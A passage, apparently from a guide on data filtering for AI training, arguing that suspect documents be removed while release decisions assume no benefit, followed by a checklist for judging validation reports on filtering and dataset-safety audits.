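These objections are reasons to limit what a developer infers from the filter, but the suspect documents should still be removed. A developer can apply the filter immediately, store the removed documents, begin a small retraining comparison, and make the release decision as if the filter had no effect. This works for filtering because the other safeguards stay in place, but not for clearing a dataset, because there the purpose of the score is to justify taking fewer precautions.

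### Checklist for judging a validation report

Where one of these questions has no good answer, it is safest to use the scores only for choosing documents to read.

- **Decision:** What will the developer do because of the scores, and who would notice if they were wrong?
- **Behaviour:** Did the researchers measure the behaviour itself, on the scale that the decision uses, or only the loss on chosen answers?
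- **Intervention:** Did they change the data in the way the developer plans to, with groups of a similar size and at the same stage of training?
- **Comparison:** Did the scores beat random removal of the same amount of data, and a cheap alternative such as a keyword search or a language-model judge?
- **Noise:** How many seeds did they use, and how many standard errors from zero are the effects?
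- **Range:** How many independent settings did they test, and do these include the type of document and behaviour in question?
- **Size:** Did they predict the effects before retraining, and how often did the results fall inside the prediction intervals?
- **Reversals:** How many of the filters that the proxy favoured made the behaviour worse, and out of how many?
- **Selection:** How many methods, settings and filters did they try, and did they test the winner on new training runs?
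- **Scale:** How many tenfold increases in compute separate the largest retrained model from the model that the decision concerns?
- **Misses:** If the conclusion is that a dataset is safe, what share of known harmful datasets did the audit catch, and was the harm in them planted or diffuse?
- **Follow-up:** Has confirmatory retraining begun, when will it finish, and what will the developer do if it fails?
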